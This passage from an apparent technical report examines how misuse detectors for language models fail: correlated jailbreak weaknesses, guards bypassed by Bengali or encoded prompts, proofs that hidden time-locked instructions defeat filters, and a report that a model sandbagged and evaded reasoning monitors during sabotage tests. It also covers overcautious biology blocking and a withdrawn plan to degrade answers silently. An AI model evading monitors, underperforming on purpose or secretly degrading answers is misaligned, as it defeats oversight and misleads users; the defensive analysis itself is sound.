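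Averages over nine kinds of attack show the same pattern. The share of attacks that GradSafe let through rose from 64% with Llama-3 to 99.5% with Vicuna, and Gradient Cuff's rose from 27% to 57%. WildGuard's stayed at 35%, and GuardReasoner's hardly changed. On one set of Bengali prompts, however, Gradient Cuff let through 15% with Llama-3 and none with Vicuna. A threshold that suited Llama-3 may have suited Vicuna badly, which would exaggerate the overall decline in detection.

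The results for Llama Guard show that a detector can be separate from the model it guards and still fail on the same inputs. It blocked the same number of prompts for Vicuna and Llama-3, but prevented 59% of Vicuna's harmful answers and only 21% of Llama-3's. Few prompts could get harmful answers from Llama-3, and most of those could also get past Llama Guard. A detector's independence therefore depends on which model it guards, and an operator can't infer it from a test with a different model.

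### The same model with a different prompt

The simplest way to add a detector is to ask the guarded model, in a separate call, whether a request is harmful. Both calls rely on the same knowledge, so if the model has never learned that a chemical is dangerous, asking it again won't help.

Asking a model separately whether a prompt is unsafe can help when the model recognizes the danger but answers anyway. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with harmful prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset. They asked a model whether each prompt was unsafe, then had the same model answer it normally, and an automated grader rated the answer. For about 5% of these prompts, the model recognized the risk but still gave a harmful answer. Uppaal and colleagues found a similar gap between GPT-5.4's judgments and its answers in their tests of ambiguous requests.

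How much this helps depends on how often the model gives harmful answers to harmful prompts. A separate question could prevent half of those answers if the model gives them to 10% of harmful prompts, but only a tenth if it gives them to 50%.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector from the guarded model's own inclination to refuse. It compares how likely the model is to begin its answer with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and how likely it is to begin by agreeing:

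score = average log-probability of refusing openings − average log-probability of agreeing openings.

A high score suggests a harmful request. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the check took about 14 milliseconds on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Across five datasets, the method's average F1 was between 0.843 and 0.861, depending on the guarded model, and the best of nine dedicated guard models scored 0.856.

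The method did less well on WildGuardTest, the dataset that concentrates on jailbreaks, where it scored between 0.808 and 0.821 while the four best guards scored between 0.884 and 0.897. The circularity argument could explain this, because a jailbreak works by making the model more likely to agree, which directly lowers the score that should expose it. But several dedicated guards scored even lower, including Llama Guard 3 at 0.768, so a detector based on the guarded model can beat a poorly matched separate one.

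A detector that is itself a language model also reads the attacker's text, which may contain instructions aimed at the detector. Wang and colleagues tested guards built from language models on 203 prompt injections, which are texts that try to give a model new instructions. None abandoned its safety check to do something else, but they flagged only a modest share of the injections. A general chat model acting as a detector might be easier to divert, because it is trained to follow instructions.

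### Models from the same family

A detector often comes from the same company as the model it guards, and the two may share training text, examples of what to refuse and training methods. To find out how much such overlap matters, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with models that other researchers had pretrained (taught to predict text) on 25 collections of data, with three separate runs per collection. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples.

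The researchers collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the prompts' success rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the success rates followed exactly the same pattern on both models.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining run, data and safety training | 0.984 |
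| Data and safety training | 0.811 |
| Safety training only | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run changes which attacks work. When two models came from different runs on the same data, the same jailbreak template, out of 91, was the most effective on both in only 27% of pairs. When they came from the same run, this happened in 67% of pairs. A detector fine-tuned from the guarded model is therefore more likely to fail on the same attacks as that model, and using a detector from another run may reduce this risk.

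The two still share most of their weaknesses, however. When Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, those prompts succeeded 93% as often on a model trained in a separate run on the same data. Changing the data as well reduced this only to 92%. An attacker's strongest prompts for one model would therefore work nearly as often on the other.

The researchers tested models with at most 1 billion parameters and measured whether the models refused, not how well they worked as detectors. The two models in each comparison had the same safety training, so the study can't show how much different safety training would help.

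Models from different companies can share errors too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. In its simplest form, it is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is how often the models would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two detectors each judge 90 of 100 requests correctly. With independent errors, both would be right on about 81 and both wrong on about 1, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are in fact both wrong on 7, they agree on 94, and the similarity is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. The raw agreement has risen by only 12 points, but there are seven times as many requests that both get wrong.

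Goel and colleagues applied the full measure to 130 models on two multiple-choice tests. This version also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and preliminary results suggested that changing the network design might not be enough to prevent it.

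*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had not publicly stated any direct relationship between the models. The fact that different companies made the detector and the model is therefore weak evidence that their errors will differ.

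Asking more models doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

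These three studies used general tasks, mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning. A detector trained on thousands of examples of misuse may differ much more from the chat model it guards. Anthropic's first classifiers are good evidence of this, even though they came from the same family as the model they guarded. They raised refusals of held-out jailbreak attempts from 14% to over 95%, so they must have stopped at least about 94% of the attempts that the model would not have refused.

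### Detectors that use the model's activations or written reasoning

A probe depends on what the guarded model has understood, as He and colleagues' tests with encoded requests showed, but not on whether the model refuses. When a model recognizes a request as dangerous but still writes a harmful answer, as Yang and colleagues found can happen, a probe can catch the request if the activations still represent it as dangerous.

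An attack that changes how the model represents a request could defeat both the model and a probe that reads its activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores differed usefully from a separate classifier's, but this does not settle whether the probe and the model fail together, because it compares two detectors. A direct test would take attacks that had got harmful answers from the guarded model and count how many the probe flagged.

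Developers also monitor the reasoning that some models write before they answer, called the chain of thought. A detector that reads this reasoning depends on how candidly the model describes what it is doing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

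OpenAI found no evidence of coded messages hidden in the reasoning, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Most of the evasion occurred in tests where OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring. This offers limited reassurance about misuse, because a jailbreak is a way to get a model to follow instructions it should refuse. OpenAI did not report testing whether users seeking dangerous help could cause the same evasion. It concluded that it needs ways to check models beyond reading their written reasoning.

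### Labels and test results from the guarded model

A developer may have the guarded model label the detector's training examples or grade its test results, because expert reviewers are slow and expensive. The results then don't show the errors that the detector and the model share.

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful answers, and the guarded model, acting as the judge, labels 20 of them harmless. The detector learned from the same judge's labels, so it misses those 20 as well.

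| | Judge says harmful | Judge says harmless | All harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector catches | 78 | 0 | 78 |
| Detector misses | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The measured recall is 78 of 80, or 97.5%, but the true recall is 78 of 100, or 78%. The developer believes the detector misses 1 harmful answer in 40, when it actually misses more than 1 in 5. A larger test with the same judge would make the measured figure look more precise without correcting the error.

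Such a test can also give a better detector a worse score. If a new detector catches 15 of the 20 answers that the judge overlooked, its true recall rises to 93%, but its measured recall stays at 97.5%. The test counts the 15 extra catches as false alarms, so a developer relying on these results would keep the worse detector.

Another model is a safer judge, but it may still favour models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others' answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation was weaker but remained after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model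 was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

A judge's errors can be large even if it has no connection to the model under test. Chang and colleagues used a separate model, WildGuard, to decide whether answers to jailbreaks were refusals. Based on WildGuard's labels, the tested models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time on average. The researchers corrected this estimate to 27.8% after an audit of the labels.

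Two people also labeled 1,200 answers without seeing WildGuard's verdicts or which model had written each answer. By their labels, models from the same pretraining run still had more similar weaknesses, though by a smaller margin. WildGuard was therefore more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how often any of them failed.

Reviewers can find the 20 missing answers in the example only by examining some of the answers that both the judge and the detector passed. When harm is rare, a random sample of these answers may contain no harmful ones, so the developer should also include answers that experts already know to be harmful.

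### When a separate detector understands less than the model

A detector that is very different from the model it guards can fail on inputs that the model handles easily. Separate detectors are usually much smaller than the models they guard, because they have to run on large amounts of traffic. They may not understand a language, a code or a technical argument that the model does.

In another test by Wang and colleagues, Llama Guard let through 95% of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali when it checked only the request. Llama-3 on its own gave a harmful answer to 4.4% of the same prompts. That rate may be low partly because Llama-3's Bengali is poor, since the grader counted only the most harmful and detailed answers. Adding Llama Guard left the rate unchanged.

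A larger detector isn't always much better. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the smallest Qwen3Guard model had an average F1 of 0.845, and one with 13 times as many parameters reached 0.856. GuardReasoner let through 35% of the Bengali prompts, far fewer than Llama Guard. A detector's performance depends on whether it has learned to handle the kinds of text that the guarded model can process.

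An operator may therefore have to choose between a capable detector that shares the model's weaknesses and a less capable one that doesn't. Suppose 1,000 attacks include 100 that beat the guarded model. Detector A, from the same family as the model, catches 950 of the attacks but only 50 of those 100. Detector B, from a different family, catches 800, including 75 of the 100. A has higher recall (95% against 80%), but it lets through 50 harmful answers, while B lets through 25. B is the better choice for this model, at least until attackers adapt to B.

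### What the impossibility proofs cover

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use two mathematical arguments to argue that filters that judge text by its meaning can't work in general. The first uses Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A detector would face this problem if it had to decide, for every program a model might write, whether the program was malicious. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point to the difficulty of detecting malware as evidence that the problem is hard in practice.

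The second argument applies to answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden after the transformation if the user can reverse it. Any answer could then be a transformed version of a forbidden one. Without information about which transformation the user is using, the detector has to permit either every answer or none.

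This proof concerns whether an answer could hide something forbidden, whereas a real detector estimates how likely that is. A soup recipe could be coded instructions for opening a suitcase, but almost no one who asks for a soup recipe has the code. An operator can also block text that looks encoded, with little effect on ordinary users. An exchange classifier also sees the request, which may contain the instructions for encoding the answer. Glukhov and colleagues note that the second proof does not cover checks on the request.

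Glukhov and colleagues also raise the more practical problem that a detector checking each answer alone can't stop a user from collecting harmless parts in separate conversations and assembling them into something harmful. They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem, control access and monitor users.

More precisely, Ball and colleagues proved that for some models, no detector much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. This holds for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, and producing the harmful prompts takes about as much computation as producing the innocent ones. The theorem covers detectors that learn by querying the model but don't have full access to its internals when the detector is in use.

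The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that can be locked quickly but take a set amount of computing time to open. One proposed design requires repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Cryptographers believe that no one can skip steps without knowing the primes. In the proof, harmful prompts contain a locked instruction in place of the random variation found in innocent prompts. The guarded model runs long enough to open the instruction, but the faster detector does not.

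Two further theorems cover detectors with much more computing time, but only for models that cooperate with the attacker through a cryptographic key. Another theorem concerns detectors that check both the request and the answer. It shows how to construct, for any model, a second model whose harmful answers no efficient detector can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the detector runs for longer than the model. This result assumes a standard of harm that neither the model nor the detector can consult. That assumption might fit a business plan whose damage appears only after someone carries it out, but it is a poor fit for instructions that an expert would recognize as dangerous.

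Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make a model safe and that safety requires access to the model's internals. Their theorems support only the narrower claim that no external filter of the kinds they study can be guaranteed to work for every possible model. The theorems don't estimate how many attacks would get past a particular detector on a particular model, or show that a detector with access to activations would succeed.

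They also ask how anyone would ensure that a filter as capable as the model it checks behaves well. That is a serious question if the filter might pursue goals of its own. Guarding against misuse by outsiders is easier, because the developer can train the filter to make one decision and test it on known attacks.

Ball and colleagues' theorems give a designer reason to use a detector that can use the guarded model's internals and match its ability, but the circularity argument is a reason to use one that doesn't rely on the model at all. Neither is enough to decide which detector to use, so the operator has to measure how each one performs with the model it will guard.

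### A checklist for judging independence

1. List every point at which the guarded model or a relative contributes to the detector, including its starting weights, training examples, labels, activations and test results.
2. Attack the guarded model with no detector running, keep the attacks that get harmful answers, and measure the detector's recall on those alone. Report how many there were. If the detector catches all of only 20 such attacks, its true miss rate on similar attacks could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.
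3. Have experts label a sample of answers without seeing the verdicts of the judge or the detector. Include answers that both passed and answers already known to be harmful.
4. Run the same prompts with a less well-aligned guarded model. If recall falls sharply even after resetting the threshold, the detector depends on the model's own safety training.
5. Test the detector in the languages, encodings, document lengths and technical fields that the guarded model can handle.
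6. Try at least one detector with different starting weights and training data on the attacks from step 2, and compare how many each detector catches at the same false-positive rate.
7. Repeat the tests whenever the guarded model changes, even if the new version has the same training data, because a new training run can change which attacks succeed.

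## Setting the threshold and choosing what happens when the detector fires

Even a detector with a low error rate will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system flags. On average, the detector catches 9.5 of the harmful requests and flags about 500 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 9.5/509.5, or about 1.9%, so the gate stops about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one.

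Catching all ten harmful requests would raise the detector's precision to only 2.0%, while halving its false-positive rate would raise it to 3.7%.

A precision as low as 1.9% may be acceptable. Most smoke alarms go off for burnt toast far more often than for fires, and people keep them because a fire does so much more harm than a minute of noise.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

The earlier rule for blocking a request comes from comparing expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the request is harmful, given the evidence the detector has. With *L* again the harm from answering a harmful request and *B* the loss from refusing a harmless one, answering has an expected cost of *pL*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Refusing is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*L* gives

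*p* / (1 − *p*) > *B* / *L*.

The left side is the odds of harm. When a miss is far worse than a false alarm, nearly everyone just above the threshold is harmless.

The rule applies to each request, so an operator who looks only at averages can set the threshold wrong. Suppose the operator in the example lowers the threshold, which raises recall to 97% and the false-positive rate to 0.2%. The gate now catches 9.7 harmful requests, 0.2 more than before, and stops about 2,000 harmless ones, 1,500 more than before. That is 7,500 more harmless requests stopped for each extra harmful one caught. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should have left the threshold where it was, even though the gate stops an average of only 206 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches.

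Base rates also determine how suspicious a text has to look. The odds of harm are the base odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the rule becomes

likelihood ratio > (*B* / *L*) / base odds.

In the example, the base odds are about 1 to 100,000. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the gate should refuse only texts that are at least 100 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If a miss is 1,000,000 times as bad, the required ratio falls to 0.1, so the gate should refuse even a text that is several times more common among harmless requests than among harmful ones. An operator who considered misses that bad for all its traffic would have to close the service, and one who considered them that bad only for a single subject, such as virology, would block nearly everything in that subject.

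Nobody can measure *L* well for a catastrophe that has never happened, and reasonable estimates may differ by factors of thousands. The rule is still useful in reverse, because any threshold implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If an operator accepts 7,500 more false alarms to catch one more harmful request, others can ask whether it considers a miss at least 7,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

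### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic deliberately sets some of its classifiers to fire on a band of requests it believes are harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic says its cyber classifiers let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe.

The extra margin protects against errors in the detector's scores, including errors that attackers cause. If the detector's probabilities were exactly right, the cost rule would need no margin, because *L* already accounts for the damage a miss could do. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.9 in plain words, and an attacker can lower the score to 0.6 by rewording it. A threshold of 0.8 stops only the plain version. Lowering it to 0.5 stops both, but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

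A margin also makes small bypasses less dangerous, because an attacker who gets a request just past the boundary may obtain only something the operator was blocking out of caution. It no longer protects against a disguise that lowers the score by more than the width of the margin, as a universal jailbreak might. The margin also blocks some harmless users' requests every day, whether or not anyone is attacking.

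### How the action changes the threshold

The calculations so far assume that the gate refuses. A gentler action inconveniences harmless users less, but it may give attackers more help.

| Action | What a harmless user loses | What an attacker still gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The whole answer | Nothing from this request, except a sign that the detector fired |
| Stopping mid-answer | The rest of the answer | Whatever appeared before the stop |
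| Limited answer | Practical detail | General information, plus any detail the model fails to leave out |
| Fallback | The difference in quality between two models | Whatever the weaker model will provide |
| Undisclosed degradation | Quality, and a way of knowing which answers to trust | A worse answer that may still be useful |

Let *c* be what an action costs a harmless user, as a share of the cost of a refusal, and let *h* be the share of the harm that it prevents. The action is better than a full answer when

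odds of harm > *cB* / *hL*.

Suppose again that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless user. Suppose also that falling back to a weaker model is a fifth as bad for that user as a refusal, and prevents 90% of the harm from a miss. Fallback is then better than a full answer when the odds that the user is harmful are above 1 to 4,500. Refusal is better than fallback only when the odds are above 1 to 125, where preventing the last 10% of the harm outweighs the other four fifths of the inconvenience.

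| Odds that the request is harmful | Cheapest action |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1 to 4,500 | Answer in full |
| Between 1 to 4,500 and 1 to 125 | Send to the weaker model |
| Above 1 to 125 | Refuse |

If refusal were the only action, the operator would step in at odds of 1 to 1,000. Adding fallback spares some people a refusal, but it also makes it worthwhile to act on much weaker evidence, so the gate affects more harmless people in total.

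Fallback is useful only if *h* is greater than *c*. If the weaker model prevented 10% of the harm but hurt harmless users a fifth as much as a refusal does, either a full answer or a refusal would be better than fallback at any odds.

### Refusals, limited answers and stopped answers

Refusal is the easiest action to reason about, because the attacker gets nothing from the request. It is also the action people like least. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to play a series of roles. One role was a humorist collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book. In the malicious version, the humorist wanted jokes that could be turned against a group of people. Each participant read eight questions, each with a motive and a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance, and rated every reply.

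The replies were a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related information, a general answer without usable detail (which the researchers call partial compliance), and a full answer. People were less satisfied with each of the first four than with a full answer. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Whether the participant was playing an innocent or a malicious user had almost no effect on the ratings overall.

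From this, Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on writing better refusals rather than on detecting intent. The study supports improving refusals more strongly than it supports giving detection less attention. It measured how people felt about the replies, not whether the replies would have helped an attacker, and people playing malicious users were also happiest with a full answer. Developers still need some way to decide who gets only a partial answer, and the researchers acknowledge that accurate detection of intent would help direct refusals at the right users.

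Partial compliance, the best-liked kind of refusal, may leave people unaware that they are missing a detail they need. The researchers define it as an answer that looks cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, without saying so. The study didn't include a partial answer that states what it leaves out, which might keep most of the benefit without misleading anyone. The participants were also playing roles, and the researchers could not check how well they kept to them.

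Models rarely give partial answers on their own. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested gave partial answers less often than they withheld an answer in other ways. Several of the reward models they tested, which score answers during training, ranked partial answers last. A developer who wants partial answers probably has to train the model to give them.

OpenAI has done this since GPT-5 in 2025 through safe-completion training, which is meant to produce the most helpful answer the safety policy allows. The model judges what its answer would contain instead of simply accepting or refusing the request. If someone asks which cleaning products react dangerously, the model can say which ones to keep apart and why, without giving quantities or a method. The traveller and the thief get the same answer to the same question, so the model does not have to guess which one is asking.

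Under the cost rule, a limited answer works well when the harm depends on details that few harmless users need. It prevents most of the harm (*h* is high) and still gives most users what they need (*c* is low). But a virologist who needs a working laboratory method needs the missing details, so a limited answer is nearly as bad for them as a refusal.

A limited answer also depends on the guarded model to leave out the dangerous details. GPT-5.4 sometimes failed to do this in Uppaal and colleagues' tests. An output classifier can provide a second check by stopping the answer if such details appear.

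Stopping midway causes its own problems. A reader who loses the end of an explanation can still use the beginning, but an agent's unfinished command to a computer is usually useless. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) tells developers to discard unfinished tool calls because other software cannot read them. An agent may also have changed only some of the files it was working on before it was stopped, so the user has to work out what state the system is in.

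### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic relied heavily on fallback when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners, without the safeguards that would have obstructed their work, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers. These covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation (copying the model by training another on its answers), and help with developing frontier AI.

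Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners.

When a classifier fired in Anthropic's own apps, the system sent the request to the newest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) and told the user. Developers using Fable 5 through its API got a refusal unless they had turned on fallback, which they had to do in each call. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can omit this setting. The same false alarm could therefore leave one person with a somewhat weaker answer and another with no answer.

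With fallback turned on, one false alarm could also keep later turns of the conversation on the weaker model, because the text that had set off the classifier was still in the history. Anthropic reduced the financial cost by charging nothing for the input if a classifier blocked a request before the answer began, and a tenth of the usual price for input to Opus.

Results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, give a rough estimate of how much performance users lose to fallback. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of Fable's attempts falling back to Opus 4.8. If those attempts had ended in refusals, Fable would have scored about 18 points below Mythos instead of 3.7, assuming Mythos would have done as well on them as on the rest. On these tasks, fallback therefore lowered the score about a fifth as much as refusal would have.

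This is only one benchmark, and chance may explain part of the 3.7-point gap. Still, the loss was larger than the difference between the models would suggest. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own, 5.3 points below Mythos 5, so using it for a fifth of the attempts should have lowered the score by only about one point. The flagged tasks may have been ones where Mythos 5 had a bigger advantage, or changing models partway through a task may itself hurt performance.

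Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to VKTR, a trade publication. If the true figure was close to 5%, they triggered much more often than the safeguard Anthropic had tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Even with 20 exchanges per session, a rate of 0.05% would affect only about 1% of sessions.

An average also doesn't show how unevenly the blocking affects users. Most people never ask about the blocked subjects, but some ask about little else. Anthropic did not report a separate result for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because its cyber classifiers block that kind of task. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

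### What fallback leaves an attacker

Fallback can prevent only the harm that the stronger model would have added:

harm prevented = harm with the stronger model's help − harm with the weaker model's help.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model doesn't hinder an attacker if that model can do the whole task. For example, when Anthropic reviewed the June bypass of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, it found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities, so sending those requests to Opus 4.8 would have withheld little.

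Harmless users lose out because of the same difference in ability. On the hard questions of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%, so for work like that, fallback takes little away from either a biologist or an attacker. It takes much more away from both in exploit development, where Mythos 5 scored much higher than Opus 4.8. Fallback is most useful when the stronger model's advantage lies mainly in dangerous tasks.

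An attacker may also get more help than the weaker model alone would give. If a classifier fires partway through an answer, the developer's system can keep what Fable 5 has written and have Opus continue from there. By then, an attacker who mainly needed a plan might already have it. When several agents work on a task, only the agent that set off the classifier moves to Opus, and the others continue on Fable 5. Someone who divides a harmful project into parts can use the stronger model for every part that looks innocent.

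Improving the weaker model also raises the limit on harm. By August 2026 Anthropic was falling back to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which gave harmless users better answers but presumably gave attackers more help too. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5, but does not say by how much. An operator that always falls back to its newest permitted model needs to check this difference in capability with each release.

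Fallback can be combined with outright blocking. Anthropic kept its older classifiers, which block harmful chemical and biological requests, on all its recent frontier models. A person who asks outright for help making a weapon may still get a refusal, while one who asks an ambiguous biology question gets an answer from Opus. This resembles the three bands in the earlier table.

### The plan to make some answers worse without telling users

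Anthropic first planned to quietly make Fable 5's answers worse for requests about developing frontier language models, rather than use fallback. The plan appeared on page 13 of the system card, which stated that the change "will not be visible to the user", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers whose powerful systems might lack adequate safeguards. In a statement to Fortune (2026), the company also cited national security, giving the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimize their own chips.

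According to the training company Data Science Dojo, the original card estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 in every million requests, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. But if every organization sent the same amount of traffic, the affected ones would have had roughly 30% or more of their requests degraded on average. Organizations that develop language models probably send more traffic than most, so the real share may have been lower.

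One argument for hiding that the detector fired is that an attacker who sees a refusal or fallback knows to reword the request and try again. An attacker who instead gets a plausible but poor answer may not realize there is a detector to get around, and may waste time acting on the answer.

The same argument shows why the plan was so harmful to everyone else, since a legitimate researcher could waste time in the same way. A user who knows that an answer came from a weaker model can check it more carefully or use another service. Without a notice, even users with no connection to the restricted subject have reason to wonder whether a poor answer was an honest mistake or deliberate. The cost rule counts only the users whom the gate affects, but secret degradation also reduces trust among all the others, even when the flag rate is low.

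Critics made a similar point. AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less capable without notifying him. Understanding AI reports that other critics worried academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model reliably.

Anthropic withdrew the plan late on 10 June, the day after the launch. Requests about frontier model development would instead fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Anthropic revised the system card to match a day later.

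The withdrawn measure was also hard to build. According to the revised card, early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with apparent distress. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase signs of distress. A developer who deliberately degrades a model has to test how much worse its answers become, since the damage may go further than intended.

Fallback does not always come with a notice either. In other companies' products, the developer decides whether to show one. If a classifier fires before the answer begins, a streamed reply starts with text from Opus. The record of which model answered arrives with the final message, where a developer can find it but an ordinary user would not.

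### Narrowing the biology gate

Fable 5's gate was broadest in biology. The Understanding AI article reports that its author asked the model "What is protein?" the day after the launch, and the system switched him to Opus. The system had stopped doing this by the time he published the article.

One of Anthropic's own tests suggests why the company was so cautious and what benefit was lost as a result. Anthropic paired six PhD biologists, three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, with specialists in language models. Each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus. Two of the microbiologists' teams did better than all three plant disease teams in both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

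Six teams are too few to establish much. But if the result is even roughly right, the model can replace some scarce expertise, which raises *L*, and save a legitimate biologist months of work, which raises *B*. Anthropic treated the test as its strongest piece of evidence that the model might help develop new biological weapons, although it judged overall that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for that danger.

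Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked instead of delaying the whole model. Most users got it sooner, but those who needed it for biology were worse off.

On 7 August the company replaced the biology classifier with a narrower one. It had added detail about harmless uses to the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content, consulted experts on the changes, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People could now expect far fewer interruptions when asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

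A cut of that size can come from a higher threshold or a better detector. Raising the threshold on the same detector lets more harmful requests through, whereas a better detector can reduce false alarms without losing recall. In the example that opened this section, cutting false alarms from 500 to 75 while keeping recall at 95% would raise precision from 1.9% to about 11%.

Anthropic's account suggests that most of the improvement came from better detection. The company says the new classifier distinguishes harmless from dual-use requests more accurately, and that it verified the classifier would still generally fire on harmful and dual-use content. But the announcement does not give recall before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the narrower classifier misses more of that content.

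The 85% figure also doesn't show how many people the whole set of safeguards still affects, because it covers only biology. After the June bypass, Anthropic had added a cyber classifier that flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests, so the share of all sessions that fall back may have dropped by much less than 85%.

### A public health emergency

The harm from a false alarm can change suddenly. In 2026, an outbreak of Andes hantavirus aboard a cruise ship killed three people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ended its response on 24 June, after nearly two months, according to the medical news outlet AJMC. During the outbreak, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with CDC researchers trying to work with information about a pathogen. *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon* (Digital Trends) attributes the report to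 the *Wall Street Journal*, and *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions it.

Neither account names the model, but it was probably not Fable 5. Most of the response took place before Fable 5 launched, and the public could use the model for only three days before Anthropic suspended it on 12 June. Earlier Claude models had biology safeguards too. In May, the Hacker News user pell described asking Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine (*Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*). The system paused the chat and offered to continue it with the older Sonnet 4.

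It is unclear how much the restrictions delayed the CDC's work, so the case doesn't provide a figure for *B*. But it illustrates why a fixed threshold may work badly during an outbreak. Many more doctors, researchers and worried relatives ask about the pathogen, so a given question is less likely to come from an attacker. A delayed answer can also do more harm than usual. Both are reasons to answer more requests. But an attacker could use the outbreak as cover, so an operator would be safer loosening the restrictions for verified public health bodies than for everyone.

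OpenAI has been more reluctant to refuse. According to Digital Trends, the company's executives did not want its models to refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers rely on them. That choice has its own risks. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users asked it about poisons and biological weapons. Experts who later reviewed some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges, but only after the users had received answers.

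## Combining the detector with other safeguards
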